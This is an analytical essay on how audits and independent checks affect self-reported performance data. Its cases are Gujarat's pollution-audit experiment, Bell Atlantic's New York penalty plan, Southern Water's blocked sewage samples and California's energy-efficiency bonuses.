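An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence than Edison's case on how common distortion is and whether better audits reduce it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors' pollution readings with independent readings from the same factories. The experiment also changed how auditors were assigned to about half the factories.

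### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. Each factory chooses and pays an outside auditor, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases.

The Gujarat High Court included several safeguards in the audit system it created. Audit staff need technical degrees, an audit firm can work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor can lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. A factory that submits no audit risks closure and the loss of its water and electricity supply.

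Low prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry sued to abolish the audit requirement because the board did not follow up on the reports, but lost the case.

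### The experiment

The researchers worked with the board in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly split a provisional list of 633 factories into two groups, then removed those that turned out not to need an audit. That left 233 factories under a new system and 240 under the usual one. Most made textiles.

Under the new system, used for the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew how likely a recheck was, but the visits were unannounced.

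In the second year the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the recheck and divided it by the standard deviation of the rechecks, to combine pollutants measured in different units. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then averaged those two figures. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor with ten assigned factories would lose 175,000 rupees by falling from the top group to the bottom one. The score was flawed because an overstated reading could cancel out an understated one.

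### What the rechecks found

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked factories under the usual system, whose auditors had not been told to expect it. The distortion was clearest in readings of particles in boiler smoke, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the limit and that 73 per cent had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The rechecks found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

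The rechecks did not show the cluster of readings that auditors reported just below the limit. They would have shown it if the cluster had either of two innocent causes: factories cleaning up only as far as the law required, or the regulator setting the limit at a level most of them could just meet. The rechecks also showed more very clean factories than the audits did, probably because some auditors wrote down a figure just under the limit instead of measuring.

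The pattern held across eight air and water pollutants. The percentages below follow from the paper's regression estimates, so they are approximate.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Readings just under the limit, according to rechecks | 10% | 9% |

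The share of readings within the limit differed by 29 percentage points between auditors' reports and rechecks. That gap fell to about 5 points, a reduction of 81 per cent.

Part of the 29-point gap may have arisen because factories knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, so even an honest auditor would record an unusually low figure. But this does not easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, and factories under the new system also knew the dates. The researchers did not choose which factories to recheck under the usual system at random. They favoured those whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the 29 points are a better estimate for those auditors than for the whole state.

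In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems over the two years, and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new one. The same firms gave less favourable reports when the factory had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

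### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at the others. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extreme readings also had a large influence on the estimated fall, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent.

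The board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest factories responded. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70 per cent when it was above ten times the limit. A moderately dirty factory therefore had little to fear from an accurate report. Accurate reports seem to have reduced pollution only where heavy penalties were likely, which is evidence against tying little or no money to performance once the payer can trust the numbers.

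### Which part of the treatment worked

If a lie has a 20 per cent chance of being detected, the fine must be at least four times the gain from lying to make honest reporting the better choice. In the first year the researchers announced no penalty for inaccurate auditors, yet reports were more accurate from the start. One explanation is that random assignment and central payment removed most of what an auditor gained by lying, so even a vague fear of losing future work was enough to deter it.

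When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomize it, so something else may have changed at the same time. They had too few factories to test each part of the new system separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, a factory that can choose its auditor will still look for a lenient one, even if the payer sets the fee.

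Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They warn that the effect could weaken after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

The experiment supports outside measurement when the payer chooses the measurer and checks her work. It is strong evidence against letting the measured party hire her, even when her term is limited and she can lose her licence. Rechecking one reading in five was enough to remove most of the false reports, which gives some support to audits. But the factories never measured their own pollution for these reports, so the experiment did not directly test whether audits keep self-reported numbers honest.

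### Telephone companies that paid their competitors

US regulators tried something closer to that proposal with local telephone companies, which measured their own service and paid competitors when it was poor. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the regional Bell companies could sell long-distance service in their own regions only after opening their local networks to competitors. A competitor in New York could rent lines from Bell Atlantic or resell its service, but it then relied on Bell Atlantic to connect customers that Bell Atlantic wanted for itself.

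Regulators feared that a Bell company would stop cooperating once it had permission to sell long-distance service. The Massachusetts Department of Telecommunications and Energy calls this "backsliding" and describes the penalty plans as a self-executing remedy for it. In December 1999, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave Bell Atlantic this permission for New York, the first approval in the country. The FCC's *Application by Bell Atlantic New York for Authorization Under Section 271* (1999) describes New York's penalty plan in detail.

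Bell Atlantic had to report 152 metrics every month, and 122 of them could lead to payments. The metrics included the average time to complete an order and the percentage of appointments missed. If Bell Atlantic provided a similar service to its own customers, it had to treat competitors equally; otherwise, the state set a fixed standard. For example, Bell Atlantic had to provide space for competitors' equipment in its buildings within 76 days, and the FCC expected it to meet that deadline 95 per cent of the time.

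### The test and the payment

Random variation can make service to competitors look worse in a given month even if Bell Atlantic treats everyone alike. For averages based on large samples, the plan therefore used a modified *z*-test:

*z* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (*s*₂ × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the averages for competitors' customers and Bell Atlantic's own, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the corresponding numbers of orders, and *s*₂ is the standard deviation for Bell Atlantic's own customers. Suppose Bell Atlantic completes 10,000 orders for its own customers in an average of 5 days, with a standard deviation of 4 days, and 400 orders for competitors in an average of 5.5 days. Then *z* is 0.5/0.204, or about 2.5. The FCC treated a difference as statistically significant at the 95 per cent level, which here means a *z* above 1.645, so competitors received worse service. With only 100 competitors'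 orders, *z* would be about 1.2, and the half-day difference could easily be chance.

The standard version of the test also uses the variation in a company's service to competitors. This version leaves that out so that a company can't make poor service harder to detect by making it erratic. At a 5% significance level, about one test in twenty still shows a difference when there is none.

*Issues in Post-Entry Performance Planning* (Darr, 2001) explains how the plan calculated payments from the results. The plan grouped metrics by four ways of entering the market, such as reselling Bell Atlantic's service or renting parts of its network. Each metric scored 0, −1 or −2, depending on how poor the service was. The plan then took a weighted average of the scores in each group and used a table to convert it into a payment.

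In an invented example, the resale group has $12 million a year, or at most $1 million a month. Three metrics with weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent score −2, 0 and −1, so the weighted average is −1.2. If the payment is zero at −0.5, the full amount at −1.5 and rises evenly in between, Bell Atlantic owes $700,000 for the month. A competitor that buys a quarter of the resold service gets $175,000 off its bill.

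The four groups shared $75 million a year, which could double in some circumstances. Another $75 million depended on twelve critical measures. For these, a competitor that received poor service for two months got a credit even if average service was good, so Bell Atlantic risked a payment if it singled out one competitor. Smaller schemes brought the cap to $269 million, or 36 per cent of Bell Atlantic's 1998 profit from local service in New York. (Darr puts one of these schemes at $58 million instead of $34 million.) Bell Atlantic could not recover the payments by raising its customers' rates.

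Critics thought the cap was too low. MCI WorldCom, a competitor, estimated that Bell Atlantic could gain more than $600 million a year from poor service, but the state commission called a similar study flawed. The FCC replied that the plan did not have to offset the whole gain, because Bell Atlantic also faced antitrust suits and could lose the right to sign up new long-distance customers. Darr adds that very large fines may lead a company to spend more to hide its conduct.

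### Competitors' records as a second source

Bell Atlantic's competitors kept their own records, which most people affected by a metric don't do. A competitor knew when it had placed an order and when its customer's line began to work. It also received money when Bell Atlantic's figures were poor, so it had a reason to look for mistakes. Darr stresses that outsiders should be able to reproduce the results, partly so that the company and its competitors can compare their data. Bell Atlantic promised to keep its data open to review and to investigate when competitors disputed its accuracy.

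But in an equal-treatment metric, competitors could check only the figures for their own orders, not those for Bell Atlantic's customers. In the earlier example, Bell Atlantic could report that its own customers waited an average of 5.4 days when they had waited 5. The *z* value would fall to about 0.5 and the penalty would disappear, even though every figure about competitors' orders was true. Fixed standards were safer in this respect because competitors could check from their own files whether Bell Atlantic had met a 76-day deadline.

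Competitors also had a reason to exaggerate, since they were paid when Bell Atlantic served them poorly. The plan let Bell Atlantic ask the state to disregard data affected by competitors' "inappropriate" behaviour. The FCC found this exception vague but expected the state to use it rarely. Two sources with opposite interests are still more useful than one, because an auditor can concentrate on the orders they disagree about.

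### What the outside checks found

Before approval, the accounting firm KPMG spent a year acting as a mock competitor so that it could test the service directly instead of relying on Bell Atlantic's records. According to Bell Atlantic, KPMG examined more than 900 criteria and recorded 49 problems. It also found errors in less than 1 per cent of over 2,000 billing transactions. According to the FCC, the tests revealed many shortcomings, which Bell Atlantic corrected before KPMG tested again. KPMG concluded in its final report that the systems could handle the orders competitors were likely to send.

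KPMG and the state commission's staff reviewed how Bell Atlantic collected its data. Each month, the staff recalculated the company's reports from its raw data and investigated any discrepancies. Of Bell Atlantic's competitors, MCI WorldCom considered this extremely valuable, while AT&T thought it incomplete. Recalculation can catch arithmetic errors and cases the company wrongly left out, but it can't catch a false completion date in the raw data.

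Two months after the approval took effect, Bell Atlantic (2000) announced $10 million in credits to competitors for problems with its ordering systems. Under an agreement with regulators, it also accepted stricter standards and paid $3 million to the US Treasury. Poor service had consequences, but this does not establish that the monthly metrics were accurate.

It is also hard to judge whether the plan's penalties would deter false reports. Breaking its terms could cost Bell Atlantic $100,000 a day, or $3 million over 30 days. Poor results in the four market-entry groups alone could cost it $6.25 million in a month, before any doubling. If a false report avoided that whole amount, and discovery brought only repayment and a 30-day fine, lying would save money on average unless the chance of detection were at least 68 per cent (6.25/9.25). The threat to its long-distance business could mean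 that a much lower chance would deter Bell Atlantic.

Bell Atlantic later became Verizon, whose *New York Performance Assurance Plan* (2006) still provided for annual reviews and data audits. Under a New Jersey plan from Verizon (2021), the company reports its own results monthly and pays larger credits for larger or longer failures.

### How the two cases compare

| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, new system | New York telephone plan |
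|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker | The factory | Researchers, at random | State staff did the monthly checks |
| Second source | None in normal use | Rechecks of 20% of readings | Competitors' records of their own orders |
| Consequence of inaccurate reports | Loss of certificate, in theory | Lower pay for the auditor in the second year | Investigation and possible daily fines |
| Gap between reports and independent readings | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points | No comparable estimate |

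New York's plan supports audited self-measurement mainly by showing how to design it. The plan combined a second source, regular checks and large payments, and regulators could run it without measuring every order themselves. It gives much weaker evidence that the numbers were honest, because nobody checked a random sample of them against the truth, as researchers did in Gujarat. Auditors could make that comparison by matching a sample of the company's orders with competitors' records and using mock retail customers to check the half that competitors cannot see.

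A larger trial modeled on Gujarat's could test the three views directly. Some factories would measure their own pollution, subject to random rechecks and fines for false reports, while others would have an assigned auditor. Within each group, the regulator would vary the chance of a recheck and the penalty for pollution. Tamper-proof automatic monitors would record the actual pollution at every factory. The trial would have to last well beyond two years to give collusion time to develop.

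If factories that measured their own pollution reported as accurately as those with assigned auditors, payers could keep self-measurement and save the cost of the auditors. If the self-measuring factories reported accurately only when penalties for pollution were small, that would strengthen the case for tying little money to self-reported numbers, provided that pollution did not rise as a result. If only the factories with assigned auditors reported accurately under large penalties, a payer that wanted strong incentives would need someone other than the factory to measure pollution.

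## Whether a regulator can replace self-measurement: sewage works in England

Since 2009, water companies in England have tested the treated sewage they release into rivers and the sea, and have reported the results to the Environment Agency, which issues their pollution permits. The government has promised to end this system, known as operator self-monitoring, but has not decided what will replace it. Southern Water's case suggests that replacing the people who take the samples would not be enough, because the company's staff cheated without tampering with the samples.

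### How operator self-monitoring works

Before 2009 the Agency decided when and where to take samples, according to United Utilities, the water company for north-west England. Defra's *Coverage of Operator Self Monitoring* (2023), a statement from the environment ministry, gives two reasons for handing the work to the companies: polluters should pay for monitoring, and the waste and chemical industries had monitored themselves for years. Defra says the Agency also does its own monitoring and inspects sites, sometimes without warning.

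The Environment Agency's *Water companies* (2018) normally requires a company to take 12 or 24 samples a year at each of its larger works. The company sets the sampling dates before the year begins, spreads the samples over different weekdays and times, and takes a few outside normal working hours. The staff who run the works should not know the dates. Only accredited organisations may take and analyse the samples. The company normally has to report a breach within one working day of getting the result, and the Agency audits the company's procedures.

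A works with 8 to 16 samples in 12 months may exceed a limit twice without failing, and one with 17 to 28 samples may exceed it three times. These allowances protect companies from bad luck, but they also let many poor works pass. If a works is over its limit one day in ten, and its bad days fall at random, it has about an 11 per cent chance of failing on 12 samples and a 21 per cent chance on 24.

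After 12 months without a failure at a works, the company may sample there less often. Some works can go from 12 samples a year to four, so a company that hides a works' failures for a year may have to test it only a third as often the next year.

Sometimes a sampler finds nothing to sample, especially at a small works at a quiet time of day. If the company can show this with a dated photograph or flow readings, the Agency counts the visit as a pass and the company need not return. Under England's second sampling programme, which comes from European law on urban waste water, the company has to return another day.

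### How Southern Water stopped the samples

Southern Water runs 365 sewage works in south-east England, about 300 of which have numerical limits in their permits. Ofwat, the regulator that sets water companies' prices, describes in its final decision on the company (Ofwat, 2019) how staff used the rule about missing flow. Employees circulated lists of likely sampling dates. They then sent wastewater to another works by tanker, or recirculated it within the same works, so that none reached the sampling point. The sampler could not take a sample, and the works passed. Some employees felt pressure from senior managers to do this.

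This was selection at first, because staff chose which tests could take place, and it became falsification when the company knowingly reported the blocked tests as passes. Using accredited laboratories did not prevent this, because the blocked tests gave them nothing to analyse.

Southern Water later reviewed all 584 occasions between 2010 and 2017 on which samplers had found no flow. Using emails, tanker records and readings from the works, it classed 99 as very likely artificial and another 71 as probably artificial. Outside consultants checked the method, but the company did the classifying, so the correction still depended partly on the company being measured.

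If 300 works each took 12 samples a year for eight years, they would have taken 28,800 samples, and the 170 suspect ones would be about 0.6 per cent of the total. The suspect samples mattered because staff blocked those they expected to fail. The table adds back only the 99 most suspicious cases.

| | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 | 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing works, as first reported | 10 of 277 | 7 of 277 | 5 of 298 | 3 of 295 | 2 of 293 |
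| Failing works, as restated | 10 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Penalty avoided | £25.9 million | £6.5 million | £25.7 million | none | £16.8 million |

The avoided penalties total about £75 million, or about £760,000 for each of the 99 blocked samples. Including the other 71 would not change the total. In its June notice, Ofwat (2019) called these penalties "automatic" because they followed from the reported figures without any finding that the company had broken the law.

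The company avoided penalties for the first two years, although the restatement did not change the number of failing works in those years. Ofwat probably judged the years from 2011 to 2015 together. The reported results improved every year and ended above Ofwat's reference level of 98.6 per cent of works passing, while the restated results did not. If Ofwat did judge the years together, hiding later failures also spared the company penalties for earlier ones it had reported honestly.

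The penalty for 2015–16 came from a different formula. Six of the 293 works failed, so 97.95 per cent passed. This was within the dead band, which extended down to 97.7 per cent, so the company owed nothing for the number of failing works. But Ofwat also measured the share of the region's sewage that went to works meeting certain permit limits. That dead band ended at 99.9 per cent, and the full £16.8 million was due at 99.8. Southern Water had reported 100 per cent, and the restated figure was 97.41. Because failure at one large works could trigger the maximum penalty, managers had a strong reason to prevent a failure there or hide it.

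### What discovery cost the company

In December 2016 the Environment Agency told Ofwat that it was investigating Southern Water's data. Ofwat demanded documents from the company the following June, and in November 2017 Southern Water found the sampling scheme in emails it was collecting for Ofwat. Its lawyers then searched about 3 million emails and attachments. By then the scheme had gone on for about seven years under a system of hidden sampling dates, accredited laboratories and audits.

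An allowance for the delay raised the £75 million to £91.2 million, which the company agreed to return to customers through lower bills. Ofwat also decided that a penalty of £37.7 million was appropriate. It deducted £31.7 million that Southern Water agreed to pay customers instead, and £3 million because the company was returning the avoided penalties sooner than usual. That left a fine of £3 million.

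Under the honest-reporting condition, a company expecting this treatment would profit from false reports on average unless its chance of being caught was at least 72 per cent (91.2/125.9). The figure for Southern California Edison was almost the same. Ofwat could not have solved the problem with a larger fine, because the law limits its penalties to 10 per cent of turnover. The limit was about £56 million on the turnover that Ofwat used, and with a fine of that size the chance of being caught would still have had to be at least 62 per cent.

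In July 2021 a criminal court fined Southern Water a further £90 million, for illegal discharges of sewage between 2010 and 2015. If this fine counts as part of the punishment for misreporting, the necessary chance of detection falls to 42 per cent (91.2/215.9). But the court was punishing pollution, and a company that polluted as much and reported it honestly might have received the same fine. In that case, avoiding the fine was also part of what Southern Water stood to gain by misreporting, and the necessary chance rises to 84 per cent (181.2/215.9). The true figure is probably in between, because honest reporting might have forced the company to repair its works earlier and so pollute less.

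Ofwat had already fined Southern Water £20.3 million in 2007 for deliberately misreporting its customer service and for poor service. The sampling scheme was under way by 2010. The two cases involved different data and perhaps different people, but the first fine clearly did not make the company's later reports reliable.

In July 2026, Defra's *New penalties introduced in crackdown on water companies* announced penalties of up to £500,000 that the Agency can impose on the civil standard of proof, which makes a breach easier to prove than under the criminal standard. The maximum is still less than Southern Water avoided with one blocked sample. Managers who cover up pollution now also commit a crime, so the people who decide to lie can be punished too.

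Other changes give executives a new reason to hide bad results. Since 2025, executives have lost their bonuses if their company gets a one-star environmental rating or has even one pollution incident in the most serious category (Environment Agency, *Environment Secretary commits to take further action against water bosses over pollution*). Southern Water was one of four companies with one star for 2025.

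### The promise to end self-monitoring

The Independent Water Commission, set up by the government under Sir Jon Cunliffe, published its final report in July 2025. It proposed a stronger monitoring system with more automation, public data, third-party checks and inspections aimed at likely offenders. One option was automatic monitoring of treated sewage as it leaves the works, according to a trade-press summary, Envirotech Online's *UK*. The government responded by committing to end operator self-monitoring and move to "open monitoring", according to a law-firm note, Mondaq's *Independent Water Commission final report*.

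Defra's white paper *A new vision for water* (2026), published that January, repeated the commitment and promised automated monitoring with data available to the public almost immediately. It was vaguer about outside checks, saying only that the government would "pursue options" for inspections and third-party assurance. The minister Emma Hardy was then asked in Parliament for an end date, but did not give one in her April answer, *Water* (Hardy, 2026).

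In early November 2026 the EFRA Committee of MPs was still waiting for the government's Water Bill. Cook's *England's water companies post worst environmental score on record* cited the BBC as reporting that the government intended to legislate in 2027. The committee's *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* called for "robust third-party verification" of the companies' data and a clear duty on the new regulator to inspect their works. The committee opposed larger fines, having heard that they can leave a company with less money to repair the works that cause the pollution.

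At the start of December 2026, the water companies were apparently still doing their own sampling, though the Environment Agency was checking them more. The Agency's *Serious pollution incidents reduce* reported more than 10,000 inspections of the companies' assets and 3,000 compliance assessments in 2025–26.

The companies also want to stop measuring their own performance. *Monitoring and operator self-monitoring*, a statement from their trade body, Water UK, argues that the public has no faith in the system, whatever its efficiencies. Water UK has said this for several years. It does not concede that the results are wrong, but a company gains little from reporting honestly if nobody believes it, so it can have as much reason as its critics to want an outside measurer.

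Some of the distrusted results may be accurate. Water Conservators' *Monitoring Submission to Water Commission* cites a Guardian headline reporting that Anglian Water had passed thousands of pollution tests that nobody carried out. The Agency's rule on missing flow can produce such passes without cheating, and a company with many small works would have many of them, so the number alone does not show that Anglian Water acted as Southern Water did.

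Ministers have also blurred the difference between the routine sampling they are replacing and the reporting of incidents such as a burst sewer. Hardy said that water companies would no longer "mark their own homework on pollution incidents", but the Agency relies heavily on companies to report incidents promptly. Hand and Hoddinott, in *‘They are sticking two fingers up at people’*, examined more than 20,000 incident reports from 2022 to 2025 for the radio station LBC and found that over 2,100 had taken more than 24 hours. Water UK rejected the suggestion of a cover-up and said that companies were reporting more than ever. Late reports let the evidence wash downstream, and an independent sampler who visits once a month would do little about them.

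The Agency's record suggests that it would also need many more staff to take over the measurement. In 2025 it received 2,002 reports of incidents that looked serious and eventually classed 78 as serious. It downgraded 1,449 without visiting the site, according to LBC's *Environment Agency accused of 'lip-service' on sewage crisis*. The Agency replied that it bases these decisions on evidence and tends to overestimate seriousness at first. That may be right, but nobody can confirm it for spills the Agency didn't inspect.

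### What the new instruments can measure

Every storm overflow in England, where a mixture of rainwater and sewage can escape from a full sewer, has an automatic monitor that shows when it is discharging but not how polluted the discharge is. Companies are also beginning to install continuous water quality monitors in rivers, upstream and downstream of the places where sewage enters. The Environment Act 2021 requires these to measure dissolved oxygen, temperature, acidity, cloudiness and ammonia.

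The main advantage of these instruments is that they measure continuously, so a works cannot pass by performing well only on the day a sampler visits, or by learning that date in advance. If the instruments were accurate enough, a regulator could also see directly whether a works was over its limit one day in ten, instead of estimating it from a dozen samples.

But Water UK warns that the river monitors are not precise enough to check chemicals such as ammonia against the strict limits in permits, and that they do not measure many of the other pollutants that permits cover. Water UK represents the companies that would face the penalties, so it has some interest in the answer. However, the river dilutes whatever comes out of the pipe, which supports the warning.

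Suppose treated sewage makes up a tenth of a river's flow below a works, and the works releases 5 milligrams of ammonia per litre when its permit allows 3. If the river upstream contains 0.1, the mixture downstream contains 0.59, compared with 0.39 if the works had just met its limit. Monitors upstream and downstream of the works therefore have to detect an excess of 0.2. If each monitor typically errs by 0.2, the difference between their readings typically errs by about 0.28, so a single pair of readings cannot distinguish a serious breach from a lawful discharge. Averaging many readings reduces random errors but not those of a sensor that always reads low.

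Automatic monitoring in the outlet pipe looks more promising than river monitors for checking permits, because it would measure the treated sewage before the river dilutes it. It would still need laboratory samples to confirm its readings and to cover the other pollutants. River monitors are better suited to showing where something has gone wrong and where an inspector should go next.

### Who would take the samples and own the instruments

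Laboratory samples will therefore still be needed, and someone will have to collect them. In March 2026, Hardy (2026) said in *Water Companies* that the Agency had supplied initial cost information and that a full assessment was still to come, but she gave no figure.

If an independent visit and laboratory analysis cost £500, which is only an assumption, taking 12 samples a year at each of Southern Water's 300 works would cost about £1.8 million a year, or £14.4 million over eight years. The extra cost would be smaller, because the company already pays for sampling. Rechecking a random fifth of the samples, as in Gujarat, would cost about £360,000 a year. Even the full programme would cost far less than the £75 million that Southern Water's customers nearly lost. The comparison is less favourable for the country as a whole, because an avoided penalty only moves money from customers to shareholders.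 The benefit to the country from better sampling would be reduced pollution.

Independent samplers alone would not have stopped Southern Water from avoiding samples. If staff had known the date and emptied the outlet, an Agency official would have found no flow either, and the Agency itself recorded visits with no flow before 2009. Three cheaper changes would have helped more: keeping the dates secret in practice, returning soon after any missed sample, and checking the tanker records whenever a works that normally has plenty of flow runs dry. The Agency could require all three without taking sampling away from the companies. Its May 2018 guidance still counted a visit with no flow as a pass, although Southern Water had told Ofwat about the irregularities two months earlier. The Agency accepts a photograph of the dry outlet as evidence, but this doesn't show whether someone had emptied it.

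The second sampling programme would have been harder to cheat for another reason. A machine takes a small amount of water every 15 minutes for 24 hours, and the sample is valid only if it contains at least 72 of the 96 portions. Staff would have to stop the flow for more than six hours to spoil the sample, and the company would then have to repeat it.

Ownership matters even more for instruments that run unattended. Neither the white paper nor Water UK's statement specifies who would own the instruments used for open monitoring, but the Environment Act requires water companies to monitor rivers. If the companies also own, site and calibrate the monitors, they will still be measuring themselves, although with better equipment. Publishing a reading within minutes makes it harder to alter afterwards but doesn't correct the error from a sensor in the wrong place.

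When Southern Water reviewed its works, it found 991 problems at 245 of them, and 182 of the problems involved monitoring equipment or systems. An outside consultant judged that the company's figures for sewage spills in 2016 and 2017 might be accurate only to within 25 per cent. Most of this may have been neglect, but a company that loses money when a monitor shows a breach has little reason to repair a broken monitor quickly.

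The regulator could own the instruments, or hire a contractor and recover the cost from the companies through a levy. The companies would probably keep their own sensors, since they need readings to run the works, and the two sets of readings could be compared. If the companies own the official instruments, the regulator could at least treat missing data as a breach unless the company proves otherwise, reversing the rule that Southern Water used. That would sometimes punish a company for an honest breakdown, so it would need to allow for a few hours of lost readings a month.

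### How to tell whether the new system is better

A change in the number of reported pollution incidents would not prove whether open monitoring had worked, because better monitoring should find some incidents that companies now miss or hide. The Environment Agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry performance* counts 2,991 pollution incidents in England and Wales in 2025, 84 of them serious. The annual total could rise while the rivers got cleaner.

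A better test would compare both systems with the same independent measurements. Before the old system ends, outside samplers could make unannounced visits to randomly chosen works and measure how often treated sewage exceeds its limits. If companies' own samples exceed the limits 2 per cent of the time and the independent ones 5 per cent, about 600 samples from each source would have an 80 per cent chance of revealing the gap. At £500 a visit, the independent samples would cost £300,000. The regulator could then introduce open monitoring at a random half of the works and repeat the comparison. If the gap shrank at those works and stayed the same at the others, that would indicate that the new system is more accurate.

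Records of when the instruments stop working would also help. If faults are accidental, they should be about as common at clean works as at dirty ones, and no more common just before a breach. If the gaps in the data cluster where independent samples show the worst pollution, companies have found another way, besides a dry outlet, to avoid being measured.

Accurate numbers reduce pollution only if someone acts on them, so to find out whether rivers benefit, the regulator would have to measure ammonia, oxygen and aquatic life downstream of both groups of works for several years. All this would have to start before the companies stop sampling, because afterwards nobody will be able to measure how inaccurate their old results were.

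## Whether the results paid for are real: energy savings, vaccinations, families and hospital infections

A good enough instrument can measure what a sewage works discharges, but payers often want to buy an improvement, and for that an accurate count is not enough. Suppose a government pays a training company $1,000 for every jobless client who finds work, and the company claims 100 successes. If ten of those clients never got a job, an auditor can discover the false claims by telephoning the employers. If 60 of the other 90 would have found work without the training, the claims for them are true, but the government has paid $60,000 for nothing. Employers' records can't show which 60 they were, so the payer can only estimate their number, usually by looking at how similar people fared without the programme.

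### California's energy savings

A company that sells energy has little reason to help its customers use less. Between 2006 and 2008, four California utilities, including Southern California Edison, spent $2.1 billion of their customers' money on energy efficiency, much of it on subsidies for light bulbs, appliances and industrial equipment. The California Public Utilities Commission made this attractive to shareholders by offering the utilities a share of the net benefits (the value of the energy saved minus the cost of saving it). They would get 9 per cent if they reached 85 per cent of the commission's savings goals and 12 per cent if they met the goals in full. They would pay a penalty if they fell below 65 per cent. The commission expected rewards to start at about $176 million, so a small difference in measured savings could be worth a lot of money.

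A meter shows how much energy a household used, but not how much it would have used otherwise. The savings therefore had to come from a calculation:

net savings = *N* × *u* × *r*,

where *N* is the number of devices installed, *u* is the energy each one saves, and *r* is the share of the savings that would not have happened without the programme. Customers who would have bought the device anyway are called free-riders.

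Suppose a utility subsidises a million bulbs and reports savings of 40 million kilowatt-hours, assuming that customers install all of them, that each saves 50 kilowatt-hours a year, and that *r* is 0.8. Evaluators then find that customers installed 750,000 bulbs, that each saves 40 kilowatt-hours, and that *r* is 0.5. None of these corrections is enormous, but together they reduce the savings to 15 million kilowatt-hours, more than 60 per cent below the utility's claim.

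The utilities used commission-approved values of *u* and *r* from before the programmes began. The commission's staff and their consultants later checked installations, took field measurements and estimated how many customers were free-riders. The California Public Utilities Commission's *2006-2008 Energy Efficiency Evaluation Report* (2010) compares both sets of electricity results with the savings goals, and includes earlier programmes.

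| Programme years | Utilities' reports | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 118% of goal | 104% of goal |
| 2004–05 | 127% | 79% |
| 2006–08 | 151% | 62% |

Free-riders explain only part of the last gap. The evaluators found that the equipment saved 6,497 gigawatt-hours a year, of which 4,097 would not have happened without the programmes. If 4,097 is 62 per cent of the goal, 6,497 is roughly 98 per cent. The utilities had claimed 151 per cent after deducting free-riders themselves, so about a third of the claimed savings were missing even when savings that would have happened anyway are counted. Light bulbs were a large part of the problem. According to *CPUC should scrutinize ULP evaluation results*, a post by the environmental group NRDC, one lighting programme made up 56 per cent of the net savings that the three largest utilities expected. The evaluators found that people kept the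 bulbs on for less time than the utilities had assumed.

The evaluators did not accuse anyone of falsifying data, and they expected some difference between planned and measured savings. But the utilities had little reason to correct a generous assumption. Edison lowered some of its estimates during the three years as it got new information, while the other utilities left theirs unchanged. Edison then had to ask the commission not to give it a smaller bonus than theirs for making those corrections, and the commission agreed.

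### How the commission decided what to pay

The utilities had earned $307 million under the original assumptions but owed $45 million under the updated ones. They had received $143.7 million in interim payments by the time the evaluation was finished. The commission had ruled in 2008 that they could keep such payments even if a later audit did not find the savings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PUC revises provisions of its energy-efficiency program*.

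The commission settled on $211.9 million in its *Decision Regarding the Risk/Reward Incentive Mechanism Earnings True-Up for 2006-2008* (2010), with two commissioners dissenting. It accepted the evaluators' count of installed devices, the part of the formula an auditor can check by visiting buildings. For the savings per device and the share of free-riders, it mostly went back to the original estimates. Because this left customers with more of the risk, the commission cut the utilities' share of the benefits to 7 per cent.

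The California Public Utilities Commission reasoned that a bonus should depend on things the utilities could control. The first final report showing that more buyers of efficient bulbs were free-riders came out in October 2007, almost two years into the programme, and Pacific Gas and Electric had to commit its lighting subsidies at least 120 days before the bulbs reached the market. The commission also noted that the savings goals were based on the old assumptions. If efficient bulbs have become popular and the payer lowers *r* without lowering the goal, the goal may become almost impossible to meet.

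Those are reasonable objections to a penalty but weaker reasons to pay a bonus. The commission acknowledged in 2007 that utilities would have an incentive to exaggerate their planning assumptions if nobody corrected them afterwards. In 2010 it replied that outsiders could challenge the assumptions before the programmes began. The state's consumer advocate complained that the commission was ignoring its own $97 million evaluation, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *CPUC opts to give PG&E $29.1M despite failing*.

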